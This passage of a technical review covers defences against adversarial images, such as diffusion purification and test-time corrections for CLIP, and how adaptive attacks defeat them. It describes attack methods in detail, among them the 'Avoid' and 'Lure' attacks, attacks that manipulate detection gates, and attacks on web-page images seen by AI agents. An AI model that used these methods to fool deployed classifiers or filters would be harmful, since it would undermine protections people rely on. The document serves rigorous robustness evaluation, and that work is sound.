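| DiffAttack, judged over 50 purifications | 510 | 61.57% |
| PGD, surrogate process, judged over 50 purifications | 510 | 50.59% |
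| PGD, exact gradients, judged over 50 purifications | 510 | 41.76% |

DiffAttack looks much weaker in the re-test. Du and colleagues attribute this to its approximate gradients and to the way it counted successes. Which count is right depends on the defender. An attack that succeeds by chance still matters if the service purifies each picture once and lets people try again, but chance has little effect if the service averages over 50 purifications. The surrogate attack held up better, although clean accuracy was also lower in that test than in the others, so the comparison is not exact.

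With 510 images, the margin of error is about ±4 percentage points. Repeating the same attack can also change the result. In three trials on the same 60 images, with one purification each, robust accuracy was 48%, 57% and 58%.

Averaging over 50 purifications also reduces the loss of clean accuracy. The undefended classifier labelled 95.1% of these pictures correctly. With DiffPure, it labelled 88.8% correctly using one purification and 93.3% using 50. A defender with enough computing power can therefore get roughly 42% robust accuracy while losing about 2 points of clean accuracy. This is clearly more robust than an ordinary network. Clean accuracy is also higher than adversarial training usually allows, but robust accuracy is about 20 points lower than with adversarial training.

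On 100 ImageNet pictures, the exact attack left a ResNet-50 with 22% robust accuracy at 4/255, about half the figure Nie and colleagues reported. The defence lowered clean accuracy on the same pictures from 90% to 77%. Because the sample was so small, the true robust accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 14% to 30%. Even the upper end is below the 39.11% that Lee and Kim measured for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 under a shorter attack.

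An older kind of purifier, which uses an energy-based model, did far worse. The model assigns low values to natural pictures and high values to unnatural ones, and the defence takes 1,500 small, noisy steps towards lower values. It originally scored 54.9% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under BPDA, the only strong attack that was practical for its designers to run. A later attack using exact gradients through a smoothed version reduced this to 6.1%. This model had also learned from the whole dataset, so learning the data distribution does not by itself make a purifier robust.

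### More noise with a correction

Lee and Kim also proposed a stronger defence along with their attack. It purifies each picture eight times, with little noise at first and more later, and averages the predictions over ten runs. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 90.2% on clean pictures and 55.8% under their own attack. But this method is very slow. In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) measured 47 seconds per ImageNet picture for a version with eight purifications, on a fast H100 processor.

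NADD needs about one second. It uses a faster diffusion model and adds far more noise than DiffPure, enough to leave almost nothing of the picture. To get the picture back, it mixes two directions at each early denoising step:

step = (1 − w) · (the denoiser's direction) + w · (the direction towards x + u).

Here x is the input and u is a random shift whose length lies between a minimum and a maximum. The result should lie in a ring around x, close enough to keep its content but not so close that the perturbation returns. The weight w falls as the noise falls, and the correction stops before the end so that the denoiser can finish without it.

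The point at which the correction stops matters most in NADD. When Nguyen and colleagues let it run to the end, robust accuracy fell almost to zero, for the same reason that steering had hurt GDMP. Stopping earlier raised robust accuracy against an ℓ∞ attack but lowered clean accuracy. NADD therefore has the same trade-off between robust and clean accuracy as DiffPure, but a different setting controls it.

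On 512 CIFAR-10 images, NADD had 90.2% clean accuracy and 59.5% robust accuracy under PGD with EOT. That is the best result here for a purifier under Lee and Kim's kind of attack, but it is still below the results of adversarial training. On ImageNet, NADD reached 76.23% clean accuracy and 44.23% robust accuracy at 4/255. Ordinary ResNet-50s score from about 76% to 81%, depending on training, so NADD may lose anywhere from nothing to about 5 points of clean accuracy.

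It is not quite clear which attack produced the 44.23%. The table names AutoAttack, but its figures for earlier purifiers are identical to those Lee and Kim obtained using PGD with EOT, which is usually the stronger attack against random defences. Nguyen and colleagues also leave attacks designed for NADD to future work. An obvious one would look for perturbations that survive the correction and the last few denoising steps, since the heavy noise added earlier matters less once the correction has pulled the picture back.

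### Combining a coarse and a fine denoiser

TARO works differently again. It treats purification as an optimisation problem and adjusts the picture over about 20 steps. At each step the diffusion model produces two cleaned versions. One starts from a lot of noise and gives a coarse picture u_c, which should contain less of the perturbation. The other starts from little noise and gives a finer picture u_f, which keeps more detail. The defence then moves the input towards

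u_c + γ(u_f − u_c).

With γ = 1, the target is the fine picture. The main experiments use γ = 1.4, which exaggerates the difference between the coarse and fine pictures. If a colour value is 100 in the coarse picture and 110 in the fine one, the target value is 114.

Wesego and Rooshenas report 93.4% clean and 88.3% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for the basic version, with an ordinarily trained classifier. That robust accuracy would be 13 points above the most robust model on the public leaderboard. But the attack took only 20 steps, compared with Lee and Kim's 200, and used a one-step approximation of the gradient through the purifier. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack with EOT and gradients through the whole optimisation, robust accuracy fell to 71.1% on 128 images.

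There was already a sign of this in their results with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, where the basic version kept only 69.2%. That budget is usually easier to defend against, and DiffPure in the same comparison scored 82% under it and 51% under the ℓ∞ attack. When a defence does much better against the harder attack, that attack probably went wrong.

A second version adds a network, trained on adversarial perturbations, that estimates whether the part removed from a picture looks like an attack. Its robust accuracy was 87.5% under the full-gradient attack and 90.1% under DiffBreak's low-frequency attack, with 91.0% clean accuracy. These figures are unusually high, and nobody outside the project seems to have tested them. The first comes from 128 pictures and the second from 64 in each of three trials. The first could be off by about 6 points, which is too little to explain its lead. Either the method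 is a large advance or the attacks are failing to find perturbations that would fool it. An attack on this kind of defence has to differentiate through an optimiser, which requires second derivatives of the diffusion model, and it is easy to make mistakes there. Wesego and Rooshenas checked one possible fault by removing an operation that blocks gradients inside the optimiser, and robust accuracy fell by only about a point. A longer attack with exact gradients on several hundred pictures would be a better test.

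### Making the attack expensive

In 2024, Yeh and colleagues introduced a defence meant to make attacks resource-intensive as well as difficult. They train a purifier to produce a point one step beyond the clean picture, in the direction that makes the classifier more confident in the true label. The anti-adversary layer did something similar at test time, but it had to use the classifier's own prediction. Here the true label is available because the purifier learns from training pictures. During denoising, the purifier's output moves the picture towards this safer region.

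The full defence runs two diffusion processes side by side. The second starts from a copy of the input recoloured with the colours of one of a fixed set of training pictures, one for each class, so none of its colour values come from the attacker. The defence then uses the output of the first process to restore natural colours, and repeats the procedure with less noise. An attacker has to compute gradients through every step.

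| Attack, CIFAR-10, budget 8/255 | DiffPure, robust | DiffPure, attack time per picture | Two-path defence, robust | Two-path defence, attack time per picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BPDA with EOT | 80.92% | 593 seconds | 81.25% | 6,881 seconds |
| PGD with EOT | 46.88% | 3,633 seconds | 53.12% | 22,722 seconds |

Under the stronger attack, the new defence gains 6 points and makes the attack six times slower, at over six hours per picture. The accuracy gain means little because the sample appears to have been small. Both accuracies are multiples of 1/32, and clean accuracy with the new defence was 100% in the same test, higher than the classifier's own accuracy on the full test set. In a sample of 64 pictures, 6 points would be four pictures. Yeh and colleagues also report 93.75% under DiffAttack, but explain that DiffAttack follows only one of the two paths. They acknowledge they may have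 overestimated the robustness, because their attacks approximate the gradient.

The slowness of the attack protects against someone who needs thousands of altered pictures cheaply, such as a spammer, but six hours on a single processor would not stop someone who needs only one picture to get past one filter.

PGD with 100 steps and 20 random draws runs the purifier 2,000 times, plus the work of computing gradients. Doubling the length of the purifier doubles the computation for both attacker and defender, and the defender has to run it on every ordinary picture that arrives. If the defender averages over 50 purifications to protect clean accuracy, the attacker's 2,000 runs are only 40 times the defender's work on one picture. Nothing in these defences works like a slightly longer cryptographic key, which can make an attack millions of times harder while adding almost no work for the user.

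Attacks also come to need less computing power and memory, so a defence that relies on these requirements is vulnerable to more efficient methods. In 2022 the memory needed for exact gradients through DiffPure seemed prohibitive, but by 2026 Du and colleagues were computing them on processors with 12 gigabytes of memory, in 18 minutes per picture. On the same hardware, the adjoint attack took 23 minutes and did much less damage, while the surrogate attack took 4 minutes and did nearly as much damage as the exact-gradient attack.

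The amount of computation required most hinders people who test defences. An attacker may need only one success, but an evaluator needs hundreds of images to measure a difference of a few percentage points. Each full experiment on DiffPure took Du and colleagues nine days.

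## 2025–2026: test-time defences for CLIP

Diffusion purifiers are slow for the defender as well as the attacker. Since 2025, several research groups have developed faster defences for CLIP, the model that matches pictures with text. Most of these take a small fraction of a second per picture and lower clean accuracy by only a few points. Some of the reported robust accuracies are very high, but nearly all of these were measured under oblivious attacks.

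### How CLIP classifies a picture

CLIP learned from 400 million pictures with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers v, called an embedding, and its text encoder turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. To classify a picture, the user writes a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a cat". CLIP measures the cosine of the angle between v and each phrase's embedding tᵢ, and converts the results into probabilities:

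sᵢ = cos(v, tᵢ),  pᵢ = exp(sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ/T).

The temperature T is usually 0.01, so small differences in similarity produce large differences in probability. If the cat phrase scores 0.27 and the dog phrase 0.25, CLIP gives the cat a probability of 88%. The user can change the list of classes without further training, which researchers call zero-shot classification.

Plain CLIP is as fragile as other ordinarily trained networks. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) reports an average accuracy over 16 datasets of 61.5% on clean images and 0.09% under ten-step PGD at 4/255. CLIP is also an easy target. *R-TPT* (Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) notes that few organisations can afford to train such a model, so many use one of a handful of public versions, which attackers can also download.

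Adversarial training works on CLIP, but the loss of clean accuracy is severe. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on attacked pictures from Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, using three published methods:

| Version of CLIP | Clean, Tiny ImageNet | Clean, 16 other datasets | Robust at 1/255, 16 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 57.6% | 61.5% | 2.7% |
| TeCoA | 70.9% | 40.3% | 26.5% |
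| PMG-AFT | 66.9% | 42.3% | 28.8% |
| FARE | 73.6% | 51.0% | 20.0% |

All three versions became more accurate on the dataset they had trained on but lost 10 to 21 points on other datasets. That is a poor trade-off for a model used mainly to recognise classes it has never trained on. Robustness also transferred poorly. Under attacks of size 4/255, even versions fine-tuned on attacks of that size kept only 4% to 11% accuracy on the other datasets.

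### Pushing the picture away from where it is

The test-time counterattack (TTC) of Xing and colleagues starts from an oddity that they call false stability. They add a little random noise n to a picture and measure how far its embedding moves:

τ = ‖f(x + n) − f(x)‖ / ‖f(x)‖,

where f is the image encoder. For weak noise, τ is smaller for attacked pictures than for clean ones, as if the attack had trapped the picture in a small region where CLIP gives the wrong answer. The defence has three steps:

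1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 and compute τ.
2. If τ is at least 0.2, treat the picture as clean and classify the noisy copy.
3. Otherwise, use PGD to move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, within a budget of 4/255, and classify a weighted average of the results.

At an attack budget of 1/255, TTC's two PGD steps raised average robust accuracy from 2.7% to 39.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.8 points. The anti-adversary layer and hedge defence, which had failed on ordinary classifiers, reached only 12.0% and 13.8%. At 4/255, both were close to zero, while TTC kept 20.6%. *Defending CLIP via Noise-Induced Feature Dynamics for Training-Free, Zero-shot Adversarial Robustness* (Brahma and Biswas, 2026) also reports near-zero robust accuracy for the anti-adversary layer and hedge defence at 4/255.

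TTC moves the embedding away from its starting point, but not specifically towards the correct class, so it can cause CLIP to misclassify a clean picture that fails the test in step 2. On ImageNet, clean accuracy fell from 59.7% to 49.4% with two PGD steps, and to 34.0% with the five steps that the larger attack budget required. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) also finds TTC fragile under strong attacks. It attributes this to TTC's reliance on the attacked picture itself and its all-or-nothing threshold, and proposes a counterattack guided by several altered views.

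### Averaging over altered views

R-TPT stands for robust test-time prompt tuning. It makes 64 altered views of the picture and adjusts the embedded words "a photo of a" for that one picture. An earlier method, TPT, had done this by minimising the entropy of the average prediction p̄ over the views that CLIP was most confident about. Sheng and colleagues split this entropy into two parts:

H(p̄) = average of H(p_b) + average of KL(p_b ‖ p̄),

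where p_b is the prediction for view b. The first part makes CLIP more confident about each view separately. The second, a Kullback–Leibler divergence, makes the views agree with their average. On a clean picture this does little harm. But CLIP is often extremely confident in its wrong label for an attacked picture, which can then dominate the average and pull the other views towards the wrong label. R-TPT therefore drops the second part.

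It then averages the predictions of all the views, giving more weight to those whose embeddings have close neighbours. The attacked original usually lies far from its altered copies, so its weight is almost zero.

Averaging provides nearly all of R-TPT's protection. On a ResNet-50 version of CLIP at 1/255, prompt tuning alone raised robust accuracy from 2.4% to 3.6%, a plain average over the views raised it to 41.3%, and full R-TPT reached 45.8%. Tuning helps mainly on clean pictures, where it recovers the 2.6 points of accuracy lost by averaging. Malik and colleagues found a similar result on a larger version of CLIP, where weighted averaging alone kept 61.6% accuracy under attack and full R-TPT kept 61.9%. R-TPT therefore closely resembles the averaged random crops that Guo and colleagues tried in 2017.

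### Moving the embedding

An altered view can also show in which direction to correct the embedding. Su and Balogh (2025), in *ATAC*, flip the picture and rotate it by 15 and 30 degrees each way. Let v be the original embedding and vᵢ the embedding of view i. The defence computes the average shift d̄ and how well the five shifts agree with it:

d̄ = average of (vᵢ − v),  c = average of cos(vᵢ − v, d̄).

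Flipping or rotating an attacked picture partly undoes the attack, so the five resulting shifts in its embedding should point back in the same direction. For a clean picture, they should scatter. If c, the measure of how well the shifts agree, is above 0.85, ATAC replaces the original embedding v with v + 7d̄, where d̄ is the average shift. Otherwise it leaves v unchanged. Adding d̄ once would move the embedding to the average of the views, so adding 7d̄ moves it far beyond them. Su and Balogh print the subtraction that defines the shifts in the reverse order, presumably by mistake, since that would move the embedding away from the views.

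On one processor, ATAC took only 18 seconds for 1,000 pictures, compared with 4 seconds for plain CLIP and 916 for R-TPT. *Adversarial Attacks Already Tell the Answer* (2026) bases its defence on the same difference between attacked and clean pictures as ATAC. When pictures are transformed, the embeddings of attacked ones shift in one dominant direction, while those of clean ones shift in dispersed directions.

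AOM, a defence by Tong and colleagues, uses noisy copies instead of rotated ones. It averages the embeddings of ten copies to form an anchor a, and then moves to

(1 − α)v + αa.

With α = 1.4, AOM also goes beyond the anchor, but only by 40%. Malik and colleagues found that AOM correctly labelled 73.7% of attacked images at this setting but lowered clean accuracy from 76.1% to 53.9%, because it corrects every image.

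### Filtering out fine detail

Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, use a blurred copy for the same purpose. They found that about 89% of the energy in the attack's gradient lay in medium and high frequencies, meaning changes over short distances in the picture. Blurring removes much of this. As the blur increases, a clean picture's embedding changes gradually, while an attacked picture's changes abruptly.

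Their defence, CSR, first compares the embedding of the picture with that of its blurred copy x_low. If their cosine similarity is at least 0.85, the picture goes straight to CLIP. Otherwise the defence takes three steps to

maximise over δ: cos( f(x + δ), f(x_low) ) − λ · cos( f(x + δ), f(x) ), where ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 4/255,

and keeps the best result. Like TTC, this pushes the picture away from its starting point, but the blurred copy gives it somewhere to go. In an ablation at a low attack budget, pushing away alone gave 44.7% robust accuracy on general datasets and moving towards the blurred copy alone gave 51.6%, while the combination gave 69.8%. Classifying the blurred picture directly would lose detail that clean pictures need.

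CSR depends on the attacker using fine detail. When Nie and colleagues tested an attack that shifts the colours of the whole picture, which blurring does not remove, CSR's accuracy on ImageNet fell to 3.7%, barely above plain CLIP's 2.2%. Smooth changes over large areas had also got past DiffPure. But Nie and colleagues also found that attacks using only low frequencies needed a budget of 16/255 to do as much damage as a high-frequency attack at 2/255, and left visible waves in the picture.

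### Stronger noise as a detector

Malik and colleagues found that false stability disappears under stronger noise. Weak noise leaves an attacked image inside the small region that the attack found, so its embedding hardly moves. Strong noise pushes the image out of that region, and its embedding then moves farther than a clean image's would. The same reversal occurs with Gaussian noise, colour changes and geometric transformations.

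They used this to decide when to apply other defences. Their gate adds uniform noise of up to 24/255 and activates the defence only if the embedding moves by more than 0.85. With this gate in place of TTC's own test, clean accuracy rose from 61.7% to 73.2% and accuracy on attacked pictures stayed near 70%. More than 90% of clean pictures did not trigger the defence. They chose the noise level and threshold that gave the best results on the same eight datasets, so these gains may be slightly too high, but the settings also worked on ImageNet and four variants of it.

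The same study also found that adding uniform noise of up to 48/255 to every picture, with no gate, counterattack or correction, raised accuracy on attacked pictures from 0.01% to 60.5%, almost as high as with R-TPT on the same model. Earlier papers had found noise useless because their noise was only about as large as the attack's perturbation. The new result suggests that the attacks were brittle. Similarly, in 2017, enlarging a picture by one pixel had undone most of DeepFool's perturbations.

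The gate relies on a signal that exists only because plain CLIP is so fragile, so it does not work on adversarially trained versions of CLIP, where strong noise moves clean and attacked pictures about equally far.

### What the designers report

The defences described so far are all local. *Backdoor as Probe* (2026) is a loose exception, because it detects attacked pictures using a backdoor, which does not come from the incoming picture. On ImageNet it kept 60.7% robust and 65.9% clean accuracy, compared with 60.0% and 71.2% for R-TPT. On CIFAR-10 its robust accuracy was 53.7%, compared with 82.1% for R-TPT, so the backdoor did not give it a consistent advantage over R-TPT's averaging of altered views.

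The other results come from different datasets and versions of CLIP, so only the change within each row is a fair comparison:

| Defence | Tested on | PGD attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC, two steps | 16 datasets | 10 steps, 1/255 | 61.5% → 59.8% | 2.7% → 39.2% |
| TTC, five steps | 16 datasets | 10 steps, 4/255 | 61.5% → 56.0% | 0.1% → 20.6% |
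| R-TPT | 8 datasets | 100 steps, 4/255 | 61.4% → 61.1% | 3.0% → 41.2% |
| ATAC | 13 datasets | 10 steps, 4/255 | 62.6% → 60.2% | 0.1% → 80.9% |
| CSR | ImageNet | 50 steps, 4/255 | 63.9% → 62.5% | 0.0% → 60.3% |
| TTC with drift gate | 8 datasets, larger CLIP | 100 steps, 4/255 | 76.1% → 73.2% | 0.0% → 69.6% |
| AOM with drift gate | 8 datasets, larger CLIP | 100 steps, 4/255 | 76.1% → 72.9% | 0.0% → 72.6% |

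The 3.0% for plain CLIP in the R-TPT row comes almost entirely from one aircraft dataset. Accuracy on that dataset was 23.9% both before and after the attack, so the attack probably did not run properly.

In the same ImageNet test as CSR, TTC had 40.9% clean and 2.7% robust accuracy, while FARE had 48.0% and 46.2%. CSR appears to beat FARE's adversarial fine-tuning by 14 points on both measures.

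### Whose weaknesses the attack exploits

Xing and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model's weights but not what the defender does at test time. Sheng and colleagues compute their attacks on CLIP before adaptation, and argue that real attackers would use a public model without knowing the victim's algorithm. Malik and colleagues also compute their attacks before adaptation, and say that TTC, AOM and R-TPT all follow this protocol. ATAC's main results also come from ordinary PGD, and a separate test uses adaptive attacks.

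This makes comparisons with fine-tuned models misleading. Xing and colleagues report 39.2% for TTC and 26.5% for TeCoA, but the attack on TeCoA uses TeCoA's own gradients. TeCoA has no further step at test time, so that attacker knows the whole system, while the attacker facing TTC knows the model but not the test-time step.

The CSR comparison seems to err in the opposite direction. Nie and colleagues do not say which model they attacked, but they probably computed the perturbations on plain CLIP, because their fine-tuned models barely lose accuracy. On the aircraft dataset, TeCoA's accuracy even rises from 5.2% on clean images to 7.9% on attacked ones, which is unlikely to result from an attack on TeCoA itself. If so, FARE's 46.2% shows only that attacks on plain CLIP do not transfer to it. Malik and colleagues report 25.9% for a version of FARE at the same budget, though on other datasets.

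### When the attack reveals the answer

ATAC labels 80.9% of attacked pictures correctly but only 60.2% of clean ones, and a real defence should not do better after an attack. The difference is greatest on Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. On clean photographs, plain CLIP gets 15.3% right and ATAC 16.5%, but ATAC gets 65.6% right on attacked ones.

Su and Balogh attribute this to the attacker's use of the true label. An untargeted attack uses that label to compute a perturbation that points away from the true class, so reversing the perturbation points back towards it. Suppose CLIP mistakes a truck for a bus, with similarities of 0.24 to "truck" and 0.25 to "bus". The attack lowers the truck score to 0.14. Rotating the picture undoes some of this, so the views average 0.17. ATAC adds seven times the 0.03 difference to the attacked score, which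 brings it to 0.35, ignoring the final rescaling. If the bus score has not changed, the defence now correctly classifies a picture that CLIP got wrong before the attack.

They tested the explanation on six datasets by changing how much the attack depends on the true label:

| Attack on plain CLIP | ATAC's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD, 4/255 | 81.4% |
| PGD stopped at the first wrong label | 54.1% |
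| PGD that moves the embedding, without using labels | 37.5% |
| PGD towards a chosen wrong class | 35.4% |
| Ordinary PGD, 127.5/255 | 88.7% |

ATAC still helps when the attack reveals less, since plain CLIP scored 10.0% against the label-free attack and 0.2% against the targeted one. But the last row is a reason for caution about the first. An attacker with a budget of 127.5/255 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no defence could then do better than chance. ATAC's accuracy went up instead, so the attack was far from the strongest available.

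CSR, too, was more accurate on attacked pictures (31.2%) than on clean ones (22.7%) in the aircraft dataset. Nie and colleagues also suggest that attacked pictures contain directional information about the decision boundary. On ImageNet, CSR's robust accuracy fell from 60.3% to 46.9% under PGD attacks targeting a chosen wrong class.

*ReACT-CLIP* (2026), which proposes its own gated correction, calls this label leakage. It re-examines a similar defence and finds inflated robust accuracy at all four attack budgets. The inflation is largest on datasets where plain CLIP makes many mistakes for the defence to correct. *ReACT-CLIP* therefore attacks only pictures that plain CLIP labels correctly, and re-tests the other defences in the same way, so that no defence gets credit for correcting mistakes CLIP made before the attack. However, a perturbation of a correctly labelled picture also points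 away from the true class, so the defence can still exploit it. Targeted attacks reduce the problem further, and an attack on the whole defence would avoid nearly all of it, because it would penalise any perturbation that the correction could reverse.

### Attacks on the whole defence

Most of these defences decide from a single measurement whether to intervene:

| Defence | Measurement | Intervenes if the value is |
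|---|---|---|
| TTC | movement of the embedding under weak noise | below 0.2 |
| Drift gate | movement of the embedding under strong noise | above 0.85 |
| ATAC | agreement between the shifts of five views | above 0.85 |
| CSR | similarity to the blurred copy | below 0.85 |

If the measurement looks normal, plain CLIP labels the picture, or in TTC's case a slightly noisy copy of it. Plain CLIP has almost no robustness, so an attacker who gets past the gate has nearly won. With s(x) for the measurement, an adaptive attacker can look for a perturbation that

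maximises L(f(x + δ), y) − μ · (distance of s(x + δ) from the values that count as clean).

In the defence designers' experiments, clean and attacked pictures have very different measurements. CSR, for example, separates them with an area under the ROC curve of at least 0.95, where 1 is perfect. But the attackers in these experiments had no reason to make the measurement look normal.

*You Don't Protect if You Don't Expect* (ICML 2026) identifies this as the common weakness. It finds that six recent defences for CLIP fail under basic adaptive attacks, and introduces CLIP-MAD, an attack that manipulates the measurement. CLIP-MAD does not need the full gradient through the defence, and an attacker can combine it with existing attacks. It greatly reduced the robustness of a range of defences on 13 datasets.

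Malik and colleagues justify their oblivious test by arguing that the gate uses strong noise only to detect attacks, while the defence behind it works on the original picture. But this does not protect the gate, because an attacker who finds a wrong label that survives strong noise avoids that defence.

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that adaptive attacks can defeat test-time defences, and describe one against their own. It replaces the whole counterattack with a single approximate step, so that ordinary PGD can follow the gradient through it. They give no results for this attack, but Su and Balogh tested adaptive attacks on both TTC and ATAC. Their "Avoid" attack on ATAC is designed to keep the shifts from agreeing, so that ATAC makes no correction. Their "Lure" attack makes the shifts agree, so that ATAC applies its correction, and uses EOT to raise the loss of the final result.

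| Average over six datasets, 4/255 | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious PGD | 16.5% | 79.7% |
| Avoid | 2.4% | 24.6% |
| Lure | 1.1% | 7.7% |

(These averages come from the figures for the separate datasets, and differ slightly from the ones printed in the paper.)

"Lure", the adaptive attack that TTC's designers had proposed, removed almost all of TTC's robustness. In this attack, the attacker tries to keep TTC's counterattack from moving the embedding.

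ATAC lost 72 of its 80 points of accuracy, which left it at 7.7%. Misdirecting the correction worked better than avoiding it, probably because raising the loss for the true label tends to make the shifts agree anyway. The attack took only 0.65 seconds per picture, although Su and Balogh count this time as a further advantage of ATAC. A longer attack would still take little compute and might well lower the 7.7% further.

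That figure is respectable given that the fine-tuned models are also weak at this budget. On the same six datasets, PMG-AFT, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet with attacks of 4/255, averages 7.6% under a direct attack and 34.1% on clean images, according to Su and Balogh's table. ATAC has about the same robust accuracy, and its clean accuracy is 57.3%, compared with 60.3% for plain CLIP. ATAC's 23-point lead over PMG-AFT in clean accuracy is clear, but the tie in robustness is uncertain because the adaptive tests seem to have used only about 240 images per dataset and the attack on ATAC is harder to get right.

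PMG-AFT is a fairly weak baseline, however, because it was fine-tuned on a small dataset. Malik and colleagues report 49.9% robust accuracy at 4/255, on eight other datasets, for DeltaCLIP-L, a large version of CLIP adversarially trained on far more images. No published result shows a test-time defence for plain CLIP coming close to that under an adaptive attack.

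## 2019–2026: how adaptive evaluation is done

Advice on testing a defence against an informed attacker existed years before most of the CLIP defences appeared. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues wrote the guidelines that later testers built on, which include a checklist of common mistakes. They warn against following the checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could satisfy every item, while adversarial training, one of the strongest defences, fails at least one.

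### Checking the attack

When an attack fails, either the defence is robust or the attack is bad. Much of the checklist therefore tests the attack, by looking for results that a competent attack would not produce:

- An attack with many steps should do at least as much damage as one with a single step.
- A larger budget should never help the defender.
- An attacker who can compute gradients should beat one who can only send queries.
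- At a budget of 127.5/255, accuracy should fall to the level of guessing.
- Doubling the number of steps should not make the attack more successful. If it does, the attack needed more steps.

Carlini and colleagues expect PGD at 8/255 to need up to 100 or even 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but many of the tests on CLIP used ten steps.

If a defence uses randomness, the tester should first fix the random numbers and check that the attack succeeds. An attack that fails with the random numbers fixed probably has a fault, and adding randomness back would only hide it. A tester who invents a new attack should also try it on a defence that others have already broken.

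If two attacks each leave 60% of pictures correctly labelled but fail on different pictures, as few as 20% may survive both. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend taking the worst result for each picture and then averaging across pictures, as Kulkarni and Weng later did with their nine attacks.

Tramèr and colleagues found that almost no new defences came with an adaptive attack in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did in 2020. But they still substantially lowered the accuracy of all thirteen recent defences they chose from leading conferences, using only existing techniques. The defences' designers had often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without adapting it to their own.

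The successful attacks were also simpler than the ones they replaced. Tramèr and colleagues started with ordinary gradient descent through the whole defence and added to it only when it failed. If a defence had many parts, they looked for the one or two it depended on.

They also require a consistent loss, meaning that a higher loss always means a stronger attack. Suppose a defence rejects suspicious pictures. Let a be the wrong class's lead over the true class, and b the margin by which the picture passes the detector, so that an attack succeeds only if both are positive. One perturbation gives a = 5 and b = −1, and another gives a = 0.5 and b = 0.5. Only the second works, but an attack that maximises a + b selects the first, because its sum is 4 and the second's is 1. Maximising the smaller of a and b selects the second. An attack on CLIP's gates that adds a penalty for looking suspicious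 can fail in the same way if the penalty is too small.

In another of their techniques, the attacker takes a natural picture of a different class and alters the input until its features inside the network match that picture's. This works well against detectors, presumably because the features then look like those of an ordinary picture.

### Steps for test-time defences

Croce and colleagues extended the 2019 guidelines with steps for defences that optimise something at test time:

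1. Compute perturbations on the static model, and perhaps on other models, and try them on the defended one.
2. Compare the static and defended models under attacks that only send queries, such as RayS or Square, which reads the scores.
3. Run a strong version of PGD through the full defence, with several losses and restarts.
4. If the gradients are missing or vanish, use BPDA and try different substitutes.
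5. If the defence is random, use EOT or fix the random numbers at each step.
6. Design an attack for this particular defence, and check that it beats the general ones.

The discriminator defence of Hwang and colleagues shows why the first step is not enough. Against perturbations computed on the static network, the defended network kept 56.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 32.3% on CIFAR-100, 7 and 9 points above the static network. Hwang and colleagues had tried an adaptive attack, but it did no better than an oblivious one. When Croce and colleagues attacked through the defence, accuracy fell to 43.8% and 18.2%, both about 5 points below the static network. No single attack was enough for all the defences they studied, and they ended up with eight different set-ups for nine defences.

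The first step also requires care with AutoAttack, which returns the clean picture when it fails to fool the static network. Mao and colleagues computed three attacks on the static network and reported robust accuracies of 67.8% under AutoAttack, 64.6% under 50-step PGD and 63.8% under Carlini and Wagner's attack. AutoAttack should have been the strongest of the three, but it seemed the weakest because most of the pictures it returned were unaltered. Its successful perturbations may also lie just across the decision boundary, where a small shift can undo them. A tester should instead keep the perturbation with the highest loss for every picture, even if the static network still classifies the picture correctly.

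Running AutoAttack directly on a test-time defence causes other problems, because AutoAttack was designed for fixed networks with usable gradients. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust classifiers, therefore excludes models that have zero gradients, behave randomly or run an optimisation while classifying. These rules exclude most test-time defences. The method of Singh and colleagues, which edits the last layer once and then leaves the network fixed, is one of the few that could qualify. Croce and colleagues worry that the rules may hold back useful designs. The rules also leave designers of test-time defences to choose their own attacks, which makes the results hard to compare.

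AutoAttack is not a sufficient test. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) examined a defence by Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan that combines information from several image scales. On CIFAR-100, AutoAttack succeeded at most 52% of the time, while an adaptive attack succeeded more than 85% of the time. Fort found a bug in the first version of the adaptive attack. For the corrected version, one program saved the attacked images and a separate one tested them on the original defence, so that an error in the attack code could not affect the score.

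Testers of diffusion purifiers have moved towards a common standard. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) uses 200 steps of PGD with 20 random draws per step, exact gradients and 512 test images, and averages the results over five random seeds. It uses this attack instead of AutoAttack because earlier work found it more effective against diffusion models. With 512 images, the margin of error is about 4 percentage points either way, which is larger than many of the gains that designers report.

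Oblivious and adaptive results still differ. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI agents that look at full-size images of web pages. On a small set of web-shop pages, accuracy with JPEG compression was 40.0% against an attacker who did not know about the defence and 8.3% against one who did. With Gaussian noise, accuracy fell from 39.6% to 12.1%, even though the adaptive attacker averaged over only two draws of the noise per step.

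### Random defences and repeated attempts

An attacker cannot know random numbers that the defender has yet to draw, but can often submit the same picture again. If an attacked picture fools a randomised defence 30% of the time, the defence has a 0.7¹⁰, or about 2.8%, chance of labelling it correctly ten times in a row. An attacker who submits the picture ten times therefore has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

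Ordinary robust accuracy does not show how much an attacker gains by retrying. A defence that labels 60% of attacked pictures correctly when each gets one try may always get the same 60% right, so that retrying is useless, or it may get every picture right 60% of the time, so that only 0.6% survive ten tries. A tester can tell which is true by running the defence many times on each saved attacked picture.

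*Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* calls this effect the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. The paper compared randomised smoothing with a version that reuses the same noise for every image. As the attacker repeated each query, accuracy fell for the random version but not for the fixed one, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies.

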